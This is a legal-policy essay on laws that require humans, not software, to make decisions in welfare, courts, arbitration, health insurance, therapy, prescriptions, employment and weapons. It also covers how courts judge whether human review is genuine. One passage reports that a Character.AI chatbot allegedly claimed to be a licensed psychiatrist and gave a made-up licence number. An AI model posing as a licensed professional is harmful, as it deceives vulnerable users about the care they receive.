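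Federal legislation contained 46 such provisions by 2024, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026). Most attracted little notice. The submission concerned a bolder example, a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities.

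The bill let the chief executive of the agency running the scheme have computer programs take "administrative action", which would count "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own. The action could include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let automated systems make discretionary decisions.

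The government's memorandum describes a narrower scheme than those words suggest. Before a program may make an evaluative decision, the chief executive must issue a written procedure that works like a decision tree. The answer is always yes if any circumstance on one list exists, and always no if any circumstance on another list exists. Any other case goes to a person. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect. For example, the program might approve a claim for equipment that is on an approved list, costs less than a set amount and fits the participant's existing plan.

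In effect, the chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for a whole class of cases. The rule against rigid policies forbids this without statutory authority. The listed circumstances may capture everything that matters about a late claim, but Brennan and colleagues doubt that they do so for the support a disabled person needs, because complex needs rarely fit predetermined categories. They also quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's view that a system is unlawful if it stops an administrator from exercising discretion granted by statute. That argument is much weaker when the statute itself authorises the automation.

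Much of automation's appeal comes from the volume of work. The Australian Government puts that volume at more than 660,000 payment claims a day and says nobody could process them all by hand. The agency already handles many of them with the help of computers, so for claims the new law expressly authorizes what was already common practice. But the law also lets the minister add other provisions later, by an instrument that Parliament can disallow.

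Correcting automated decisions is harder to arrange than automating them. The chief executive may replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable", but under the bill as introduced nobody else could use this power. Brennan and colleagues predicted a bottleneck, with participants having to plead with the chief executive. They also feared that treating the computer's decisions as the chief executive's own would block internal review, because an official may not review a decision she was involved in making. The July version of the bill addressed part of this problem by allowing the chief executive to review decisions the computer had made in her name. It also required the agency to publish each procedure seven days before making it.

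The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the amendments moved in the Senate on 18 August and lists none to the automation provisions. By the end of August, the NDIS had announced on its website that Parliament had passed the new laws (NDIS, 2026).

Australia still has no general statute on automated decision-making. After the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, a royal commission in 2023 called on the government to consider one. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would create a mandatory framework.

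The Nordic countries began automating official decisions earlier and with less unease. Langford (2020) recounts in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that Norway was already calculating housing benefits in 1972 by what one legal scholar called fully automated decision-making. Norway's welfare agency may now make fully automated decisions, but it may base them on discretionary criteria only when the outcome is beyond doubt. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lists automation as one of the ways to make a decision, alongside an official acting alone and several acting together. Swedish law therefore does not have to treat an automated decision as if a person had made it.

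Finland set its conditions more carefully. Since May 2023, its authorities may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it calls for case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must follow rules that people have set in advance, and anyone who does not get what they asked for must be able to seek review free of charge.

German, Finnish and Australian law all leave unusual cases to a person, but they differ in who identifies those cases. In Germany the legislature does it by granting discretion, in Finland the authority does it under a general standard, and under Australia's NDIS law the chief executive does it by writing the decision tree. The Australian arrangement adapts most easily to better software, but it lets an agency that saves money by automating more cases decide which ones need a person.

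### Judges

Legislatures have been much less willing to automate courts. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It does not explicitly require the tribunal to be human, which there was no reason to specify in 1950. But in *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020) the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, for both technical competence and moral integrity. Software might one day meet the competence requirement, but it is unclear what moral integrity would mean for software.

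The EU's AI Act takes a similar position, but only in its preamble, which states that final decision-making must remain human. The preamble guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself. The Act's binding provisions class systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, which permits them subject to conditions.

Langford is wary of treating the human judge as the obvious safeguard. Automated judging raises real concerns about discrimination, legal error, missing reasons, and an advantage for litigants who can afford to predict the system. But human judges are also opaque, and they too are affected by bias, habit and laziness. Langford wants the law to minimise these dangers whether they come from a person or a machine. The argument is strong on accuracy and fairness but less persuasive on authority, because a losing party has to accept the judgment even if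 she is sure it is wrong, and she can be asked to do so partly because the constitution gave the power to judge to a particular person.

China's courts have adopted AI enthusiastically, but China also has one of the clearest prohibitions on letting it decide cases. In December 2022, its Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows AI to assist judges but never to replace them, however far the technology advances. This rules out the argument that a more accurate system should eventually take over. AI output is for reference only, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. The opinion is court policy, though, so the court could revise it without new legislation.

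Estonia is often cited as a counterexample. Coglianese wrote in 2021 that the country was exploring an automated "judge" for small claims, but its justice ministry denied in February 2022 that it had any such project.

Court policies written since chatbots became common mostly regulate how AI may assist judges. Canada's Federal Court promised in December 2023 not to use automated decision-making tools in its judgments without first consulting the public. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, allows some uses, such as summarising text, and holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further in July 2025 and barred the district courts under its supervision from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment.

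Such policies are hard to enforce because judges deliberate in private. In October 2025 two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting error-filled orders, which the judges had since withdrawn. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the mistakes. A competent draft would probably have attracted no attention, nor would a judge who follows a risk score in sentencing without saying so.

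In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined how a judge in Cartagena had reached a decision. In a case about whether an autistic child should have to pay for treatment, the judge had put questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and included the answers in the judgment. The Constitutional Court let the result stand because the judge had decided before consulting the chatbot, but it warned that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. Like the *Pintarich* majority, the court considered what had gone on in the decision-maker's mind. Justice Kerr had pointed out in *Pintarich* that a court order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended. On that view, an order that a judge signs without reading binds the parties until someone appeals or the court corrects it.

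### Arbitrators

An arbitrator's power, unlike a judge's, comes mainly from the parties' agreement. So if two companies want software to settle their dispute, the objection that the state gave the power to decide to someone else largely does not apply.

Some countries still rule out machine arbitrators. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. England's Arbitration Act 1996 is less explicit. It describes an arbitrator's authority as personal and ends it on the arbitrator's death, which implies a human arbitrator but does not expressly require one. The New York Convention of 1958, under which most countries enforce foreign awards, does not define an arbitrator, but it lets courts refuse enforcement on grounds of public policy. A company that wins before a machine in one country may therefore be unable to enforce its award in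 another.

Providers have moved cautiously, perhaps for this reason. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final version, even though the parties' consent might have been enough to do without one.

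Consent is also a weaker justification outside commercial disputes between equals. Many consumers and employees accept arbitration clauses in standard contracts they cannot negotiate. If such a clause named an AI arbitrator, the applicant for a bank loan could lose access to a human judge by accepting the contract.

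## Laws that require a human in medicine, employment and the use of force

Licensing laws in American states reserve medical acts for people who hold a licence, so a patient generally cannot agree to be treated by software, although two companies may agree to let software settle their dispute. Since 2024 many states have extended the requirement for a human to health insurers and therapy, while Utah has begun to suspend it for some prescriptions. No licence determines who may dismiss a worker or fire a weapon, so people who want a human to make those decisions have had to write new rules.

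### Insurers may automate approvals but not refusals

American health insurers often make doctors ask for approval before treating a patient, and refuse to pay if they judge the treatment medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care wholly or partly on that ground. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

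Suppose a surgeon requests a knee replacement. The insurer's software may compare the file with the guidelines and, if everything fits, approve the operation at once. Otherwise, a clinician has to take over. The better reading of the act is that it allows these automated approvals. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, but it refers back to an older provision that restricts only denials and modifications.

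That older provision already required a clinician for refusals, and the new act makes clear that software cannot take the clinician's place. In *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that AI can make decisions far more accurately than people. But it warned that biased training data can contaminate the results and that nobody may be able to trace how the software reached them.

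Two state regulators share enforcement, one for health plans and one for insurers. The Department of Managed Health Care may inspect a plan's software and impose penalties, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime. A letter telling a doctor of a refusal must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can therefore dispute the refusal with that person, but the letter does not show how long they spent on the file, which is a central issue in lawsuits against several insurers.

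Other states followed with different wording. Texas prohibits an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly", whereas Nebraska only prohibits insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for one, according to the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*. A Nebraska reviewer may therefore rely heavily on the software if she also has another basis for the refusal. Maryland's 2025 law requires the software to account for each patient's medical history and individual circumstances and lets the state audit it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

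Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Most use a version of the weaker "solely" test. Washington also allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Utah requires reviewers to use independent medical judgment. The Illinois law covers payment for treatment already given. From 2028, software may flag a doctor's bill as too high, but a person must make or review any decision to reduce it.

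Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report every quarter how many refusals they issued and whether they used AI or other software in making them (Holland & Knight, 2026). The insurance commissioner may investigate a sharp rise. A count of refusals cannot show whether a clinician read the files, but if refusals jumped after an insurer installed new software, the insurer would struggle to attribute the rise to anything else.

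The federal government has meanwhile brought AI into a part of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, that had required little prior approval. Since January 2026, its WISeR trial has used AI vendors to review requests for selected treatments in six states. The agency that runs Medicare has promised that licensed clinicians will make the final decision to refuse a request. The trial therefore keeps the human requirement that the states impose, but still makes it easier to review, and refuse, far more requests. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the trial's funding, though neither chamber had passed the spending bill by the time of the report.

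### Therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which reserves therapy to licensed professionals and limits what they may delegate to AI. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep notes, but she needs the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. She may let it propose a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. She may not let it detect a client's emotions, make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with the client, even under her supervision.

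An adult client in Illinois cannot waive these limits, even if they would rather have a cheap AI therapist than wait for a human one. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, allows a person to accept a solely automated decision by explicit consent. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and may impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each.

The act's effect on general-purpose chatbots is less clear. Its definition of therapy is very broad and includes services meant to "improve" someone's mental health, but the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company whose chatbot comforts a grieving user could argue that it sells conversation, not therapy. Tennessee avoided this problem by regulating what a chatbot claims to be rather than what it discusses. Its 2026 law bars companies from offering AI that presents itself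 as a qualified mental health professional, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

Nevada also passed a law in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont did so in 2026. Colorado and Maine closely copied the Illinois limits. Vermont is more permissive and lets professionals use AI tools if they review and approve the services. They may also prescribe software that regulators class as a medical device. Colorado also prohibits insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs.

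States can also use licensing laws that predate AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, for practising medicine without authorisation. According to Manatt Health, one of the company's chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a made-up licence number. Pennsylvania is asking for an injunction without first proving that any patient was harmed. If it wins, states may need fewer new statutes, at least against products that claim to be doctors.

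California nearly adopted the Illinois model too. SB 903 passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

### Utah's prescriptions

A 2024 Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession to jointly relax such a state rule for one company. They can do so for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each. The rule still applies to everyone else.

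The first medical pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Under the original plan, physicians would approve the first 250 renewals before they reached a pharmacy, check the next 1,000 afterwards, and then sample 5–10% each month. The state later tightened the first step so that physicians must approve 250 renewals for each group of medications before that group moves to the second step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

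The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and called for its immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor should check each time for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that check, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

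State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. This answered the concern about the current phase but not the one about later phases, when physician review is designed to decrease. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected to that decrease, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

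In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the software would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and a physician would not have endorsed roughly 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacist. However, the sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and a disagreement does not show whether the physician or the software was right.

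In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use software to issue first prescriptions, which it had forbidden Doctronic to do. The software diagnoses mild to moderate acne from a questionnaire and a face scan, then prescribes from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the software has referred to a person.

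Physicians thus begin in the loop and end as supervisors. By the last stage, most patients will get a prescription that no doctor ever reads. In every pilot, however, a licensed physician is the prescriber of record, either by approving the order or by setting the protocol that the software follows. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, even if no doctor checked her prescription. Australia's statutes similarly treat a program's decision as an official's own.

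To advance, Nolla needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement with its physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement test treats the doctors' decisions as correct, so software that was right where they were wrong would score lower. The safety test can detect only common harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could still be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be weak evidence for riskier drugs. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the approach also shows promise for urinary tract infections and influenza.

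Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In June the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that adjusts a patient's doses between appointments, within limits set by the patient's clinician. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa went much further, proposing to license AI systems as providers in their own right. Both legislatures adjourned for the year, and Manatt Health did not expect either bill to advance.

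Insurance laws and the Utah pilots both let software approve requests and send doubtful cases to a person. This is cautious in insurance, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health. But a wrongly approved prescription can harm the patient, so the pilots, unlike the insurance laws, need limited drug lists and automatic exclusions, for example of pregnant women.

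### Dismissal and discipline

California's SB 7 of 2025, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers (app companies cut off drivers and couriers by deactivating them). An employer that relied mainly on the software's output would have needed a human reviewer to check it against other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or witness accounts. Employers could still have used software to track performance and flag people for review. The state's Labor Commissioner would have enforced the law.

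Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. His veto message agreed that such systems can harm workers, but objected that the bill required notice even for innocuous tools instead of targeting specific misuse. He also thought it too broadly restricted some practices, such as the use of customer ratings. He wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked. Those regulations, however, let an employer offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and a worker who appeals has already lost her job by the time a person reviews the case. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 7, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. Members of Congress have introduced similar bills since 2023, but none has become law.

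Directive (EU) 2024/2831 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of someone who works through a digital platform. The requirement does not cover other workers. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Software may still assign jobs and monitor how workers perform them. A worker who loses her account is entitled to written reasons and may ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Data protection authorities enforce these provisions and can impose fines similar in size to those under the GDPR.

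The directive also bars platforms from dismissing or punishing human supervisors for doing their job, which includes overriding the software. A manager who reinstates a courier against the system's advice risks being held responsible if the courier then causes trouble, whereas one who confirms the system's output can blame the system. Few other rules that favor human decision-makers address this problem.

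### The use of force

Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. Under certain conditions, it allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The human judgment can be about the time, the place and the type of target. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that no civilians are near, and launch a weapon that attacks any enemy radar it detects there during the next hour.

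The directive does not define "appropriate," and the department argues that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. The department mostly enforces the directive itself. Congress requires it to report changes to the directive, but the department can make them without new legislation.

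The rule for nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments provides for inspections. They also do not rule out software that detects a possible attack and recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide may have little other information.

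No treaty in force specifically requires human control over autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but decisions there need consensus, so any one state can block a binding text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution by 166 votes to 3 to hold consultations on these weapons in New York. Russia was one of the three opponents, and a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the weapons it was meant to control.

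Suppliers have tried to set limits by contract. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on more human judgment in the use of weapons than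 the Pentagon's own policy requires, though it did not decide how much a weapon needs.

### Protecting patients and protecting jobs

Supporters of the medical laws often say they protect both patients and professionals. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the Illinois therapy act that includes the aim of "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The act's purpose clause mentions only the people who seek therapy. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored SB 1120, according to the California State Senate. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* reports that associations of psychologists and family therapists co-sponsored SB 903 with a health workers' union. A profession's interest in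 a rule does not make its safety argument wrong, and the Utah board's point about side effects would hold even if doctors earned nothing from renewals.

The tasks a law leaves to software are better evidence of its purpose than its sponsors' potential gains. SB 1120 lets insurers automate approvals, which can eliminate a good deal of clerical and clinical work, and requires a clinician only where the patient stands to lose, which is consistent with a law meant to protect patients. The Illinois act bars software from therapeutic conversation, even with a therapist supervising and even if a trial showed that it helped. One can defend this as caution on behalf of vulnerable people, but it also protects therapists' core work from competition.

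In employment, SB 7 would have barred employers from leaving dismissals to software, but not from replacing workers with it. An employer could have replaced a whole call centre's staff with chatbots, provided that a person made the decision to dismiss them. Proposals to require human operators in driverless trucks, by contrast, would protect the work itself.

If the Utah pilots show that software renews prescriptions as safely as doctors do, the patient-safety case for reserving renewals to doctors largely disappears, but those who want to protect doctors' work will see that protection as more urgent. Their case is hard to make in a state that is short of doctors, because a patient who cannot get an appointment gains little from a rule that only a doctor may renew her prescription. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, cites a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices as reasons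 to run the pilots.

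## How courts and regulators tell real human judgment from a signature

A signature on a refusal does not prove that anyone read the file, but employers and governments have good reason to call it a review. Palmiotto notes in *When is a decision automated* (2024) that governments typically answer complaints about an algorithm by arguing that it does not make the final decision, as with the UK's visa algorithm. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues criticise the phrase "human in the loop" for reassuring people when nobody has shown that the human has any effect.

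European data protection regulators have done the most to give outsiders a way to check whether a reviewer really exercised judgment. Taken together, their guidance suggests asking whether the reviewer had the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it, access to the evidence, and enough time. It also suggests checking whether records show that reviewers ever disagree with the system.

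### Five things to check

People with the authority to override a program may be discouraged from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) reports that a trainer also warned advisers in the pilot that the ministry would check any corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves". The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes questions about whether the reviewer's job description mentions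 the power to override, and whether she can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

Competent reviewers understand both the subject and the software. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they know how often it errs, and whether they can say how its output would change if its inputs changed. Few people can do all this in a specialised field such as medicine, so the authority accepts that a team may share the work.

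The reviewer also needs evidence that the software did not have or could not interpret. An algorithm might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a manager could see that he had been at the dentist. It might treat a blank address field as suspicious, when the person's address is legally protected. A reviewer who sees only a risk score cannot catch either mistake. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator (the AEPD), repeats an example from the European guidelines in which a decision is not solely automated because the person takes other factors into account.

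Some Australian courts are stricter and require the decision-maker to know the material itself. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to "consider" objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred, but relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that this was not enough, because he had considered someone else's view of the objections. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) applies the point to Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if she agrees. If she reads only the draft, she may find it persuasive without learning what the claimant said.

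Nevada also hopes to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Neither the Dutch Data Protection Authority nor the EDPS sets a minimum time for review. The Dutch authority says there is no ideal figure because the time needed depends on the context. For example, the EDPS says that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving may take less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. The EDPS also recommends limiting reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other duties during it. Targets can prevent proper review even when the reviewer has the necessary authority and knowledge. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many staff processed debt notices without proper review because managers rewarded volume, according to the EDPS.

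A record of overrides lets someone other than the reviewer examine the first four points. The EDPS recommends logging every override and auditing a sample of all decisions, for example 10%. But recording overrides can also discourage them. The Polish handbook told staff that the system recorded every change. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff rarely made changes because they feared punishment for mistakes. An employer can reduce this effect by also examining the decisions that reviewers accepted, so that agreeing with the software is no longer safer than overriding it.

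None of this guidance is binding law. The Dutch document was a consultation draft, and the authority issued final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a test of compliance.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act will turn parts of this guidance into legal duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design its system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system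 safely. The Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, it does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

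The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

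Baum and Laux think Article 14 could protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. As they read the wording, the test under Article 22 is only whether a human took part in the decision, so someone who clicks "approve" on every file might satisfy it, whereas the test under Article 14 is whether the overseer is effective. Regulators already read Article 22 more strictly than that, so the difference is smaller in practice. However, Article 14 requires the provider to make intervention possible but sets no measure of how well overseers must perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists, which can confirm that a stop button exists, to costly experiments, which are needed to show whether anyone would press it in time.

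### Courts that looked behind the signature

Uber had deactivated several drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. It said that specialists in Kraków had examined each case and that two of them had to agree. The Amsterdam district court accepted this account in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications the specialists had or what they had assessed, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The appeal court considered the human role little more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain them.

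Uber lost largely because it could not prove what its reviewers had done. If the drivers had needed to prove that the review was nominal, they would probably have failed, because they could hardly have known what the reviewers did in Kraków. The case is also a warning about the AI Act's two-person check. Uber said it had such a check, but two reviewers may add no more scrutiny than one if they each trust the software or each other.

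In a companion judgment against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court treated drivers' fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decision-making and ordered Ola to explain how it used them. Such scores can affect drivers' income through the work they are offered, even if no one decides to dismiss them.

Austria's courts disagreed about whether giving a person the final say was enough. The public employment service, the AMS, planned to have software estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups, with an adviser making the final assignment. The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, relying on the adviser's final say. In December 2023, two weeks after the *SCHUFA* judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that the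 score might still largely determine what advisers did, despite their formal power to decide, and that the lower court had to examine this. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites the Austrian litigation when it says that an organisation must also train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

### Courts that accepted the human's word

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence of six years in prison followed by supervision. The sentencing judge had referred to his score from COMPAS, commercial software that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the software's maker kept its method secret, and that the Constitution entitled him to an individualized sentence.

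The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required each score to come with written warnings, for example that the method was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. It accepted that the sentencing judge had respected the limit because he had cited other factors and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

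That assurance is hard to test, because even a sincere judge cannot easily tell how they would have decided a case without seeing the score. A better safeguard would be to have judges record a provisional sentence before they see it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a similar method, which it calls cognitive forcing. The reviewer decides some cases before the algorithm provides its result, and the organisation compares the two.

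Canada's Federal Court asked even less in *Haghshenas* (2023). A visa officer had refused a work permit to an Iranian businessman who wanted to start an elevator company in Canada. He objected to the department's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that helps officers process applications. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. The court had to decide whether that decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not the department had used AI, and the judge wrote that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

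This approach protects an applicant whose refusal makes no sense, but it does less for one whose refusal is plausible even though nobody read the file. Software that writes fluent reasons makes such refusals easier to produce.

The four courts were answering different legal questions, which explains much of the contrast. In Amsterdam and Vienna, the legal test was whether a decision was solely automated, so the judges had to examine the human's part. The Wisconsin court applied a constitutional guarantee of fair process, and the Canadian court reviewed whether an outcome was reasonable. Neither of these two courts closely investigated the human judgment in its case, so *Loomis* and *Haghshenas* are weak authority for the view that it was real.

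### How much someone else may sort first

A reviewer who studies every file she receives still controls only part of the outcome if someone else chooses the files. Florida's courts dealt with this problem in two cases about red-light cameras. A private company's staff did the sorting in those cases, but the same problem arises when software does it.

In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a company reviewed camera images for the city and forwarded only those it thought showed a violation. An officer looked at each one and accepted it with a single click. The company then generated a ticket with the officer's electronic signature and mailed it to the car's owner. State law let only officers issue tickets, and the appeal court held that the city had unlawfully handed that power to the company.

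The Florida Supreme Court took a different view in *Jimenez v. State* (2018), which concerned the city of Aventura. State law expressly allowed an agent of the city to review the images first. The court held that a company may sort them under the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decides whether there is probable cause and whether to issue a ticket. It disapproved of *Arem* where it conflicted with this ruling.

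Aventura's arrangement was also fairly safe for drivers. The company had to pass doubtful images to the police, and a driver whose image it discarded got no ticket. The same filter would be more dangerous if it sorted job applications. A recruiter might carefully read the 50 applications that software had shortlisted, while the other 950 were rejected without any human decision. *Jimenez* suggests asking who wrote the sorting rules and whether doubtful cases reach a person, but a court would also have to ask who is harmed when the filter is wrong.

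### What review times can prove

A very short review can show that nobody read the file. In *Carrascalao* (2017), Australia's Full Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations because the immigration minister had spent at most 43 minutes on the two cases combined. Pasquale puts the submissions at more than 700 pages, which would have left the minister less than four seconds a page. Nobody could have given that much material the consideration the law required in that time, so the court did not need to know what the minister was thinking.

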